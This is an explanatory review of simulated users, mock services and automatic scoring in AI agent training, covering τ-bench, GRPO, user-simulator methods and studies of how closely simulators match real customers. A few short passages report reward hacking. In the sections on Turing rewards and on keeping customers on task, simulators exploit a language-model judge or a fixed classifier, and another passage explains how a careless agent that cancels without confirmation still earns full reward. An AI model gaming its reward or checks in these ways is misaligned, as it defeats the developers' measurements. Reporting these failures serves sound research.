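# Simulated Users, Tools and Services in AI Agent Training: How Faithful They Are and What Happens When They Are Not

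## What is simulated when an AI agent is trained, and why?

An AI agent is a language model that calls software functions, reads the results and talks to the user. Companies use agents to answer customers, change bookings and operate websites, and developers train many of them by trial and error. Training on real customers and a live reservation system would be slow and expensive, and some of the agent's mistakes would be hard to undo. Developers therefore build an environment, meaning everything the agent interacts with in training: the user, the tools, the stored data and the code that computes a score. Most of the environment is simulated, with a second language model playing the customer and a modest amount of code imitating the airline or shop.

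Fidelity is how closely a simulation's responses match those of the real user or service in the same situation. How much fidelity is needed is an open question. The sim-to-real gap, a term from robotics, is the difference between an agent's behaviour or success in simulation and with real users and services.

### A cancelled flight

A customer writes to an airline to cancel a trip they booked five days ago. The agent asks for a user ID, a reservation number and the reason. The customer is ill. The agent looks up the reservation and finds an economy ticket with travel insurance and no leg flown yet. The airline's rules allow this cancellation because the insurance covers illness. Without insurance, the customer could cancel an economy ticket only within 24 hours of booking or if the airline had cancelled the flight. The agent states what it is about to do, waits for the customer to agree,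 calls a function named cancel_reservation and explains that the refund will take five to seven business days. A program then checks that this reservation is the only thing in the database that has changed.

The episode is invented, but its rules come from the fictional airline in *τ-bench* (2024), a widely used test of customer-service agents by Yao, Shinn and colleagues. The sick customer and the aircraft do not exist in training.

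| In the episode | In training | What it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | A simulated user: a language model with a hidden instruction about who it is and what it wants | A person with a trip to cancel |
| The booking system | A mock service: functions in ordinary code, with a small database of their own | The airline's reservation and payment systems |
| The airline's rules | Service rules: a text that the agent receives with its instructions | Company policy, staff training and a supervisor's judgement |
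| The verdict | An end-state check: a comparison of the stored data with the data a correct solution would leave | The customer's opinion and the company's own review |

In other environments, a language model can write the tool's responses (a model-emulated tool), or developers can run the real software in isolation (a sandboxed real service). For agents that use a browser, developers often host a copy of a website (a site clone).

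### Learning from scored attempts

In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task and the environment returns a numerical score called the reward. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make choices from high-scoring attempts more likely and choices from low-scoring attempts less likely. This method doesn't require example conversations for the agent to copy.

A raw score is hard to interpret by itself, since a 1 on an easy task means less than a 1 on a hard one. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, deals with this by comparison. ("Policy" here is the field's word for the model in training and has nothing to do with company rules.) The agent makes several attempts at the same task, and the reward R_i of each attempt becomes an "advantage" A_i:

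A_i = (R_i − mean) / std

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group. Suppose four attempts at the flight cancellation score 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5, every score lies 0.5 away from it, and so the standard deviation is 0.5 as well. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation gets ±0.87, a smaller push in the same direction.) Every token, or word fragment, that the agent produced in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. Had only one attempt succeeded, it would have received about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. When all four scores are equal the differences vanish, and the group gives the agent nothing to learn from.

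The full algorithm also limits the size of each update and penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model. The older method PPO trains a second model, typically of comparable size, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO saves that computation by using the group's average reward instead. However, it needs more attempts per task because, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, an attempt's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other attempts in its group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question.

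GRPO trains an agent on repeated attempts at the same task, which is a reason to simulate the customer when the task involves one. If the task is to cancel a reservation, every attempt, whether there are four or 64, has to start with the same customer and the reservation still in place, but a real customer can cancel a trip only once.

The formula also doesn't account for how an attempt earned its score. Suppose the first successful attempt followed every step above, while the other never asked for a reason and cancelled without waiting for confirmation. Both leave the database in the same state, so both score 1 and receive +1, and training reinforces the careless attempt as strongly as the careful one. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a full score may be necessary for a good episode but not sufficient.

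### Users and tools as the transition function

The state of the episode consists of the database, the customer's intentions and the conversation so far. The agent sees only the messages and the outputs of its own tool calls, which makes the task a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In one recorded episode from τ-bench, a simulated customer asked for a flight from New York to Seattle, under a hidden instruction that ruled out departures before 11 a.m. The agent learned of this restriction only after it had offered two direct flights, at 1 a.m. and 6 a.m. Later the customer wanted to pay with two travel certificates, but the rules allow only one per booking, so the agent charged $250 to a certificate and $5 to a card.

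The transition function takes the current state and the agent's action and returns the next state and what the agent observes. In τ-bench it has two parts. If the agent calls a tool, a Python function changes the database and returns a result, which is always the same for the same call in the same state. If the agent sends a message, a language model playing the customer samples a reply, which can differ between runs even when the message is the same. The customer cannot see the tool calls.

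A different simulated user therefore gives the agent a different environment to learn in. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) make this argument about open-ended chat assistants in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, where they train assistants with GRPO against several simulated users. The usual simulated user is a role-playing simulator, a general assistant model told to act as a person. They write that its replies are so predictable that the transition function becomes nearly deterministic. Real people, by contrast, rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed.

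A simulation can be wrong in its transitions or in its reward. A transition error is a response that the real person or system would not have given. For example, the simulated customer gives the reservation number at once when a real one would have to search an inbox, or cancel_reservation accepts a ticket that an actual airline's system would refuse. A reward error is a wrong score, which can occur even when the responses are realistic, as with the cancellation that nobody confirmed. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, make nearly the same distinction for simulated users, between a "behavioral gap" and an "evaluative gap". They found both when they replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 people.

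The distinction matters because the two errors need largely different fixes. If the check rewards careless cancellations, making the simulated customer more realistic will not by itself correct that. A stricter check, in turn, does not prepare an agent for customers who lack a reservation number if none appeared in training. The two errors can also combine, because an end-state check reads data that the mock service wrote. If the mock accepts an action that the real system would refuse, and the reference solution relies on that action, the agent receives full reward for something it could not do in deployment.

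### τ-bench and τ²-bench

Yao and colleagues, at the company Sierra, built τ-bench to test agents. The original version covers an online shop, with 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks, and an airline, with 500 customers, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and 50 tasks. τ-bench has a simulated customer, working tools and an automatic score, which reinforcement learning also requires, and researchers who train agents this way use the benchmark to measure the result. One example is *MUA-RL* (2025), a training method for agents that talk to users while they work.

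τ-bench uses databases, functions and rules designed by hand as simplifications of real ones, though GPT-4 wrote most of the code that filled the databases. Each task pairs a hidden instruction for the simulated customer with a list of the database changes that a correct agent would make. The check works only if the instruction allows just one correct final database. If the instruction leaves out the payment method, for example, the customer may choose a different card on each run, and a competent agent can fail. To remove such ambiguities, the developers ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent on each draft, read the conversation, tightened the wording and ran it again. They finished by running every retail task more than 40 times. The paper acknowledges that tuning the instructions with one particular agent may have introduced some bias.

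The reward is r = r_action × r_output, where each factor is 0 or 1. The factor r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed, as literal text. One customer's instruction describes her as in debt, sad and very brief. She wants to return a water bottle and know what she would save under two options, so the agent must write "54.04" and "41.64" somewhere in its replies.

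Some of the service rules exist in code as well as in the text. If the agent tries to charge a card that is not in the customer's profile, the function returns an error. The cancellation rules exist only in the text, where the agent is told that the function will not check them. How much an agent depends on the text varies by domain. Removing the text lowered GPT-4o's success rate from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the retail tasks, presumably because the retail rules are close to common sense.

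Because each task can be reset, the benchmark can also measure consistency. It uses pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, whereas the more common pass@k is the chance that at least one does. For the four cancellation attempts above, two of which succeeded, the estimate of pass^2 is 1/6 and that of pass@2 is 5/6. GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 tests, solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt but fewer than 25% on all eight of eight attempts. The models tested are long out of date, but the gap between these figures shows that an average success rate can hide inconsistency.

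In the airline and retail domains, only the agent can change anything. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain where the customer can also act, using 30 functions on a simulated phone, including one that switches airplane mode on and off. The agent can enable roaming on the company's side, but it has to talk the customer through anything on the handset. A program assembles the tasks from small faults, each with functions that create it, repair it and test whether the repair worked. Combining faults from 15 groups gives 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. The telecom score depends only on those tests, such as whether the phone has service. Airline and retail keep the database check and the required-information check, which *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes as the two conditions for success there.

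The phone also constrains the simulated customer, who can look at the status bar instead of inventing what it shows. Barres and colleagues report an error rate of 16% for the telecom customer, with 6% critical errors, against 40% and 12% for the retail customer in the original benchmark. The domains differ in other ways, so the phone may not account for the whole improvement. In their other main result, success fell by around 20 percentage points when agents had to guide a user instead of operating every tool themselves, which bears directly on why the customer matters. The code of both benchmarks is public, so there is little doubt about how they work. However, some of their tasks are unsolvable or lack a single right outcome even after revisions, according to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the test.

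### Why developers simulate

Cost is the obvious reason for simulation. In 2024, a retail episode cost $0.38 for the agent's model and $0.23 for the model playing the customer, so 10,000 episodes would have cost about $6,100. Recruiting people on that scale is harder. Zhou and colleagues had 451 participants cover 165 tasks three times each, for roughly 500 conversations. A GRPO run with *DeepSeekMath*'s 64 attempts per task would need about as many conversations for eight tasks.

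Simulation also gives developers control, which matters as much as price. *Position* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) defines a simulator as software in which interactions have no real consequences. From this it derives three abilities that developers lack in deployment: running copies in parallel, resetting to any chosen state and sampling several outcomes of the same action. A wrong cancellation affects no real customer, and two agents can face identical tasks. The paper warns that methods which rely on these abilities do not suit an agent that must learn in deployment. By that standard, GRPO belongs in the simulator, because it needs repeated attempts from one starting point and live traffic provides only similar customers, never the same customer in the same state twice.

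An agent can learn from companies' records of past conversations, but those records contain replies only to what somebody actually said. Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) pointed out in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* that the best strategy may not occur in a fixed collection of dialogues, however large. With a simulated user, the agent can try something new and get a reply, but the simulator has the least data to draw on in these untried situations.

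Training dialogue systems on simulated users is older than language models. Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert, in *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000), treated the design of a dialogue system as an optimisation problem and modelled the system as a Markov decision process. Early user models predicted the user's next move from the system's last one, which made them easy to fit but often unrealistic. By 2006, researchers had developed a two-phase procedure in which they fitted a statistical user model to recorded dialogues and then ran reinforcement learning against it. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (2007), by Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, described a simulated user that needed no recorded dialogues. It had a goal, such as getting the phone number of a central bar that serves beer, and an agenda, which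 was a stack of things still to say. If the system proposed a wine bar, the simulated user added a correction to the top of the stack. After the system had trained on 60,000 simulated dialogues, 40 people tried it, and 145 of their 160 dialogues (90.6%) ended with a correct venue. This is evidence that training against a crude simulator can produce a system that works for people, though the task was narrow and the test included no competing system. The agenda-based user exchanged coded acts such as "inform(pricerange=cheap)", and the probabilities of its reactions were set by hand. By contrast, the simulated customer in τ-bench is GPT-4 with a paragraph of instructions, and it writes ordinary sentences.

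## How are simulated customers built?

Most developers still build a simulated customer the way τ-bench does, by giving a general assistant model a paragraph of instructions. This requires no data from real people. Other methods add a written character, a profile of one real user, or training on many real conversations. Developers who use reinforcement learning usually apply it to a model they have already fine-tuned on human text.

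| Method | What the model receives before each message | What its developers train it to output |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing prompt | A hidden goal and the conversation so far | Nothing new: it remains an assistant |
| Persona | The same, plus an invented character or manner | Nothing new |
| Extracted profile | The same, plus habits and quotations from one real user | Nothing new |
| Fine-tuning | A short summary of the goal and the conversation so far | The real user's next message, or a signal that ends the conversation |
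| Reinforcement learning | A goal or a user's history, and the conversation so far | Any message that scores well, for example by passing for human |

### A prompt with a hidden goal

A role-playing prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a developer can improve the simulated customer only by rewording the prompt or choosing another model.

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) told assistant models playing users to spread information over several turns, keep messages short and make occasional typos. From several prompts, they chose the one under which the model best predicted messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between ChatGPT and its users. This helped little, as an AI-text detector still gave GPT-4o's opening messages an average 3% likelihood of being human, compared with 90% for messages by real people.

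### Personas and hand-written behaviour

A persona tells the model who the customer is. *CustomerSim* (Pruksachatkun, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses 360 shopper personas, with preferences and dealbreakers tied to a catalogue of 468 products. The simulated shopper talks to a sales agent, then either adds a product to the cart or leaves. A program can check this decision because the researchers know which products suit each shopper. The decision is correct if the shopper adds a suitable product, or leaves when the agent has offered none. As the shopper, GPT-5.6 decided correctly in 73.1% of conversations. Models tended to give in to the sales agent.

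The researchers then added instructions to write more like a human, but this made two models worse at staying on task, which a simulated customer also has to do. Correct decisions fell from 41.7% to 24.9% for the small model Gemma3-4B and from 51.7% to 38.8% for GLM-4.6V, while Qwen3 barely changed. Gemma's writing became only a little more realistic. Complete, grammatical sentences fell from about 93% of its output to 83%, compared with 37% for human shoppers.

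Instructions about mood cause a different problem, because they can make a task harder by an amount that depends on which model plays the customer. Some τ-bench scenarios contain lines such as "You are extremely distraught". *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that models exaggerate such lines to very different degrees. Llama 3-70b added stage directions such as "*sobbing*", whereas GPT-4o wrote "I'm really upset right now." GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with the lines and 514 without them. Without these lines, the same GPT-4.1 agent did better on the retail tasks with all six simulator models, and its mean success rose from 61.4% to 68.4%. On the airline tasks, the mean hardly changed.

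### Profiles from real conversations

Zhu and colleagues replace the invented character with a record of a real person's habits. They began with 3.2 million WildChat conversations and kept 21,637 English ones with at least three substantive turns, from 7,311 people. GPT-4o read each person's messages and wrote up to 15 commands, each with supporting quotations. One command is to use "hmm" or "ahh" to show hesitation, and a quotation beneath it, "hmm i think the older people", shows how strong the habit is. This produced 7,275 usable profiles. During simulation, the customer says what the scenario calls for in the style the profile describes.

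To test the method, the researchers re-created 600 real conversations with and without profiles. A GPT-4o judge compared each simulated conversation with the original and marked it as a match or mismatch on five dimensions. Profiles raised the match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%. One dimension, technical knowledge, matched about 93% of the time in both conditions. On the other four, which cover personality, writing style, information sharing and pacing, the average rose from about 7% to 33%, a larger relative gain but a much lower final level than the overall rates suggest. The test may understate what a full profile can do, because in 150 of the 600 cases the researchers had to delete every quotation to avoid leaking the answer. GPT-4o also played both the user and the agent, so a second judge would have been useful.

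Realistic habits can also interfere with the task. In one airline scenario, the customer had to cancel two named reservations without affecting other passengers. A simulated customer with a terse profile wrote "proceed with cancelling the reservations as listed", and the agent cancelled four. A real person might well write that, but the benchmark counts the error against the agent even though the customer left out the information needed to avoid it.

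*MUSE* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) revises the profile over several rounds before any training. In each round, one model simulates the conversation from the profile, and a second model compares the result with the real conversation and rewrites the profile to remove the differences. The 9,776 Chinese dialogues include 1,293 from customer service, whereas most of the methods in this section rely on people chatting with a general assistant.

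### Fine-tuning on what people wrote

With a profile, an assistant model still does the writing. Naous and colleagues changed the model itself by "flipping the dialogue". Ordinary chat training teaches a model to predict the assistant's replies, whereas their version teaches it to predict the user's. GPT-4o first summarised each WildChat conversation as a high-level goal, c. Training then maximises

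log P(u_t | c, u_1, a_1, …, u_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

where u_t is the user's message at turn t and each a is an assistant reply. After the assistant's last reply, the correct output is a special token that ends the conversation. A conversation with three user messages therefore gives four training examples, one for each message and one for the ending. From 343,951 conversations the researchers obtained 1,047,930 examples, and they trained models of one billion and eight billion parameters, called UserLM-1b and UserLM-8b.

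The simulator needs a goal to steer it towards a particular task, but if the goal includes every detail, the simulator just repeats the text it was given. The researchers therefore settled on summaries that state the overall aim and leave the specifics to the simulator.

Fine-tuning on flipped conversations works well for ordinary conversational habits. UserLM-8b reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 63.5 out of 100 on when to end a conversation. Prompted assistants scored between 1 and 15 because they rarely ended one. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes this fine-tuning as a standard approach and extends it by training the simulator to evaluate each assistant reply from the user's point of view.

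This freedom can cause problems in agent training. On coding and mathematics tasks, UserLM-8b added demands that were not in its instructions more often than GPT-4o did (43.8% against 1.1%). Real users also add demands, but if the customer with the cancelled flight asks for a seat upgrade on another trip, an agent that helps will fail the end-state check.

### Why a better assistant is not automatically a better customer

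Developers train assistants to be complete, clear and accommodating. A simulated customer should behave in nearly the opposite way, giving partial information, phrasing things oddly and being somewhat stubborn about what they came for. More assistant training can strengthen habits that are wrong for this role.

Naous and colleagues tested whether models playing a user stay in that role and keep to their original request. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it did not know and asked the user for the answer. A simulated user that answers has slipped back into the assistant's role. GPT-4o avoided answering in only 39% of cases, compared with 80% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini and 94% for UserLM-8b. In another test, the assistant proposed a different topic. GPT-4o kept to its original request 71% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 89% and UserLM-8b 95%.

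User models also did better when they were fine-tuned from a base model, which has had no assistant training, than from an assistant. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to real users' messages. Among the models fine-tuned from an assistant, the one-billion-parameter version had a perplexity of 18.45, and the eight-billion-parameter version did worse, at 27.25.

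These models are old, but the pattern has not disappeared. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulators with real people and found that more capable models were not more faithful. More capable models do follow complicated scenarios better, however, and simulators fine-tuned on human text are weak at this.

### Rewarding replies that pass for human

Fine-tuning treats the message a person wrote as the only right answer, although they could have written many others. *HumanLM* (2026) instead rewards a simulator for matching the user's underlying state, such as an opinion or emotion, before it writes. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does not require a match and rewards replies that a judge cannot tell from the person's real reply.

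Their simulator, an eight-billion-parameter model, receives a user's earlier messages, a summary of that person's traits and the current conversation. It outputs a short piece of reasoning and then a reply. A much larger language model compares this reply with the real one and gives a score s from 1 (the real reply is clearly the human one) to 7 (the generated reply is). The reward is

r = (min{s, 5} − 1) / 6

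A score of s = 4, which means the judge is undecided, earns 0.5, and the reward is capped at about 0.67 for scores of 5, 6 and 7. In early experiments without this cap, the simulator learned to look more human to the judge than real humans do, which suggests it was exploiting the judge. The researchers first fine-tuned the simulator, then trained it with GRPO on four candidate replies at a time.

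They then asked 360 people to pick the real reply from pairs. On chat conversations, people chose the simulator's reply 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a version trained to match the content of the real reply and 49% for fine-tuning alone. On Reddit discussions, the simulator had no advantage over content matching (50% compared with 52%), and fine-tuning alone got 41%. The test covered single replies. In task-oriented dialogues, the researchers measured how human the simulator seemed but not whether it completed the goal.

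### Keeping the customer on task

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, reward both qualities over a whole conversation. They fine-tune a model on WildChat, much as Naous and colleagues did, and continue with GRPO using the reward

r_overall = r_quality × (r_coverage + r_naturalness + r_termination)

- r_quality is 0 if the simulator copies its goal word for word, repeats an earlier message or starts writing the assistant's part, and 1 otherwise.
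- r_coverage is the share of the task's sub-goals that the simulator has conveyed, according to a language model.
- r_naturalness is 1 if a small classifier rates the user's messages as more likely real than simulated, and 0 otherwise.
- r_termination is +0.2 for ending the conversation after conveying every sub-goal, −0.2 for ending it too early and 0 for never ending it.

A natural conversation that conveys three of four sub-goals and then stops earns 0.75 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.55. Conveying the fourth before stopping would raise the total to 2.2. Copying out the goal earns nothing, whatever else happens.

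The simulator receives only an abstract version of the goal, while the judge of coverage has the detailed list of sub-goals. If the simulator had the list, it could get full coverage by paraphrasing it, and every conversation about that task would look alike. With only the abstract goal, it has to work out the details itself. In the flight example, the simulator might be told only to cancel a trip because of illness, while the judge checks whether it identified the trip, gave the reason and asked about the refund. This method cannot transfer unchanged to service agents, because no model can infer a reservation number from an abstract goal. Gul and colleagues trained and tested only on chatbot conversations, without tools.

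They call a simulated conversation valid if it passes the quality check, ends properly, conveys at least 80% of the sub-goals and is classified as human by at least one of three detectors.

| User | Sub-goals conveyed | Passes for human | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, role-playing | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8b, fine-tuned | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
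| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

In the first two rows, the role-playing assistant conveys more of the task, but the fine-tuned model sounds more human. UserLM-2.0 improves on both, although reinforcement learning accounts for only part of its lead, because its fine-tuned starting point was already ahead of earlier simulators. Passing one detector of three is also a lenient test. On the strictest detector, which the researchers trained separately against each simulator, the model's average probability of being real fell from 25.3% to 9.4% during reinforcement learning. Staying on task may therefore have made the model sound less natural. Complicated tasks remain hard, and only 12.6% of conversations with seven sub-goals were valid.

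The naturalness reward was hard to get right. With a fixed classifier, the simulator reached the maximum reward within 75 training steps by writing longer messages in fewer turns. Gul and colleagues therefore retrained the classifier every 25 steps on the simulator's latest output. With the fixed classifier, only 11.3% of conversations passed for human, compared with 42.0% without any naturalness reward. Rewards from two versions of a language-model judge also did badly, at 14.0% and 24.5%. This seems to contradict the results of Wang and colleagues, who also used a language-model judge. But Gul and colleagues' judge had nine billion parameters and scored whole conversations, while Wang and colleagues' had 397 billion and scored single replies with access to the user's history. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches under the same conditions.

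Rewarding a simulated customer for staying on task can also leave its way of talking unchanged. Pruksachatkun and colleagues trained Gemma3-4B to simulate shoppers for women's clothing, mainly rewarding decisions that fit the persona. On laptops, a category not used in training, the share of correct decisions rose from 39.7% to 65.4%, though fine-tuning alone had already raised it to 59.3%. The simulated shoppers still spoke almost entirely in complete sentences.

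### Training for difficult behaviour

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, combine most of these ingredients in a simulator for training agents. They first train models of four and nine billion parameters to predict the human's next message, using 21.2 million examples from 62 collections. Because these examples don't include people's reasons for writing what they did, the second stage uses 2,155 conversations in which people reported their reasons for each message and their reactions to the assistant's replies. The simulator learns to write a private thought before each message, and the agent sees only the message.

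The third stage is reinforcement learning on 24 tasks at once, one of which teaches difficult behaviour. To define difficult behaviour, the researchers had GPT-5.6 search the 2,155 conversations for uncooperative moments and merge the results into 13 categories. The most common was judging an answer by a standard the user had never stated. Others include adding requirements after the assistant has made progress, refusing to answer a clarifying question, and insisting on something after hearing that the rules forbid it. In training, the simulator talks to a fixed support agent in customer-support scenarios for up to eight user turns. Two thirds of the scenarios assign it a difficult behaviour to act out, and the rest assign none.

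A language model scores each conversation for whether the behaviour occurred (e), whether it came at a sensible point (p), naturalness (n) and consistency with the scenario's facts and rules (c):

r = (2.0e + 1.5p + 1.0n + 0.5c) / 5

The reward is halved if the simulator describes the behaviour instead of acting it out, which is meant to prevent the theatrical customers that written instructions produce. The difficult behaviours come from people using a chatbot, so an airline's customers may be difficult in other ways. The reward also gives more weight to behaviour than to the task. If scores run from 0 to 1, a customer who is convincingly difficult but contradicts the booking record throughout can still earn 0.9.

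## How closely do simulated customers behave like real ones?

Simulated customers are usually more polite than people, give more information at a time and complain less, and agents tend to succeed more often with them. The main evidence comes from two studies that replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with people and kept the rest of the benchmark. In both, the people were paid participants acting out a written task, so neither study compares simulated customers with a shop's actual customers.

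### 451 people on τ-bench

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Participants read a τ-bench instruction in a side panel, played the customer in a chat window and typed a stop command when the matter seemed finished. The agent was always GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks. This produced 495 conversations and let the researchers compare people with other people. The same agent then served 31 simulated customers on the same tasks, 27 of them general-purpose models and four trained specifically to write like users or play characters.

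The researchers kept only the conversations that GPT-5 accepted as good role-play. They checked this filter on 51 conversations that one of them had labelled. The researcher approved 34 of the 36 conversations that GPT-5 accepted, and six of the 15 it rejected. GPT-5 was instructed to check whether participants had made a reasonable effort and had avoided inventing facts. The filter may therefore have removed some of the carelessness that real customers show, in which case the true gap is wider than the measured one.

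### Scoring the resemblance

A program counts features of the customer's messages, such as polite words, hedges and order numbers. For each feature, the Sørensen–Dice coefficient compares the simulator's value M with the people's value H:

Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o used a polite expression such as "please" or "thanks" in 49.0% of its messages, while people did so in 15.3%. The similarity score, which would be 100 if the two rates were equal, is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The score doesn't show whether a simulator is too polite or not polite enough, since one that was polite in only 4.8% of its messages would also get about 48. And because the score compares averages, a crowd of identical, mildly polite customers can score as well as a realistic mixture of curt and effusive ones.

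Averaging the features gives four behavioural scores: communication style (D1), information pattern (D2), clarification (D3) and reaction to errors (D4). The User-Sim Index combines them with two other measures:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the conversation agree with people's. ECE, the expected calibration error, measures how much the agent's success rate with the simulator differs from its success rate with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The researchers sort the tasks into five difficulty bins, take the absolute difference between the two success rates in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of tasks. If half the tasks fell in a bin with success rates of 80% and 60%, and the two rates were equal in every other bin, the ECE would be 0.10.

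People compared with other people scored 92.7 on the index, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. A company's newer models were not reliably better than its older ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. OpenAI's GPT models were the exception, and became more faithful as their general ability increased.

Simulators differ most from people in communication style, where people score 87.4 and no simulator in the main comparison exceeds 60.8. On each of the other three behavioural scores, the best simulator comes within ten points of people, but a different simulator is best each time. Phan and colleagues later applied a five-part version of the index, without the ratings, to models from 2026. People score 91.8 on this version, GPT-5.5 scores 76.7 and Claude Opus 5 scores 69.3, so newer assistants have not closed the gap. Phan and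 colleagues' own simulator, MIMESIS-9B, scores 80.2.

### Four differences in behaviour

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the four dimensions with contrasts like those below. UserLM-8b is the simulator fine-tuned on real ChatGPT conversations, and CoSER-8B was trained for literary role-play.

| Dimension | Measure | People | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | GPT-4o 1.0% |
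| Communication style | Messages with a polite expression | 15.3% | GPT-4o 49.0% |
| Information pattern | Order numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers per message | 2.6 | UserLM-8b 4.8 |
| Clarification | Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | GPT-4o 14.6%, UserLM-8b 3.0% |
| Clarification | Messages that express certainty | 1.0% | UserLM-8b 10.6% |
| Reaction to errors | Messages that change course or propose an alternative | 8.4% | GPT-4o 19.1%, CoSER-8B 16.5% |

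One retail task shows the first two dimensions together. The customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and ZIP code. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o wrote "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273", and volunteered that it didn't remember the order number. The participant needed eight turns to get through the task, and GPT-4o needed three. An agent trained only with simulated customers like this one would get little practice at drawing out missing details.

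When clarifying a request, some simulated users sound too unsure and others too matter-of-fact. GPT-4o hedges about requests that its instructions state plainly, while UserLM-8b sounds as if it is reciting facts.

When the agent pulled up the wrong booking in an airline task, the human participant answered "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. GPT-4o apologised, asked for help finding the right booking and told the agent to add three bags to the wrong one in the meantime. The numbers for this fourth difference are the least reliable of the set, because the program counts angry words and changes of plan in every message, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake. Zhou and colleagues also chose the example conversations to illustrate the pattern.

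The researchers tried to correct these habits by prompting GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% that people produced on the same tasks. But uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and signs of emotion became rarer. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Results from one prompt on 50 tasks don't rule out a better prompt, but they show that correcting one habit can disturb others.

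### How often the agent succeeds

GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of the tasks when people played the customer. It completed more with most general-purpose simulators in that role, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", in which the simulated customer supplies what the agent needs, tolerates its mistakes and never loses patience.

| Who played the customer | Agent, as each paper names it | Tasks completed |
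|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-5.2 | 63.6% |
| Most general-purpose simulators | GPT-5.2 | Above 63.6%, up to 77.8% |
| Four specialised simulators | GPT-5.2 | Below 63.6% |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.5 | 82.4–84.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-4B, with no training for the role | GPT-5.5 | 48.7% and 47.6% |

The last two rows come from Phan and colleagues, who compare them with a rate of 63.6% that they say GPT-5.5 achieved with real people. The original study reports the same figure for GPT-5.2. The scores for people's behaviour also match, so Phan and colleagues probably reused the original human baseline. If people faced GPT-5.2 while the newer simulators faced GPT-5.5, some of the gap of 19 to 21 points comes from a better agent rather than easier customers. The original study's 14-point gap is smaller but more reliable, because people and simulators faced the same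 agent.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the specialised simulators make the task harder because they are bad at following complicated instructions, not because they are more realistic. A τ-bench customer has to remember an order number, a preferred payment method and perhaps a second choice if the first is unavailable. If the simulator forgets one of these, even a competent agent will leave the database in the wrong state. UserLM-8b sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. The specialised models' low index scores, from 46.9 to 67.2, fit this explanation, although the researchers did not test it directly. The Qwen results also support it, because those small models had no training in human behaviour and still lowered success by about 15 points.

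Success rates can therefore match even when behavior differs, since a simulated customer who is too helpful and too forgetful might also produce 63.6%. The ECE is a somewhat stricter test because the rates have to match at each level of difficulty. MIMESIS-9B has an ECE of 0.069, no larger than the 0.081 between groups of people, while GPT-5.5 has 0.188. But MIMESIS-9B scores only 51.8 on communication style, so a simulator can seemingly reproduce how hard customers are to serve without reproducing how they write, though the doubt about the human baseline applies to this result too.

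### Different simulators and different people

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. On τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rates varied between runs, with standard deviations of 1.2 to 3.5 points, but the spread of nearly nine points across simulators is as large as many differences between agents. Success rates obtained with different simulators are therefore hard to compare.

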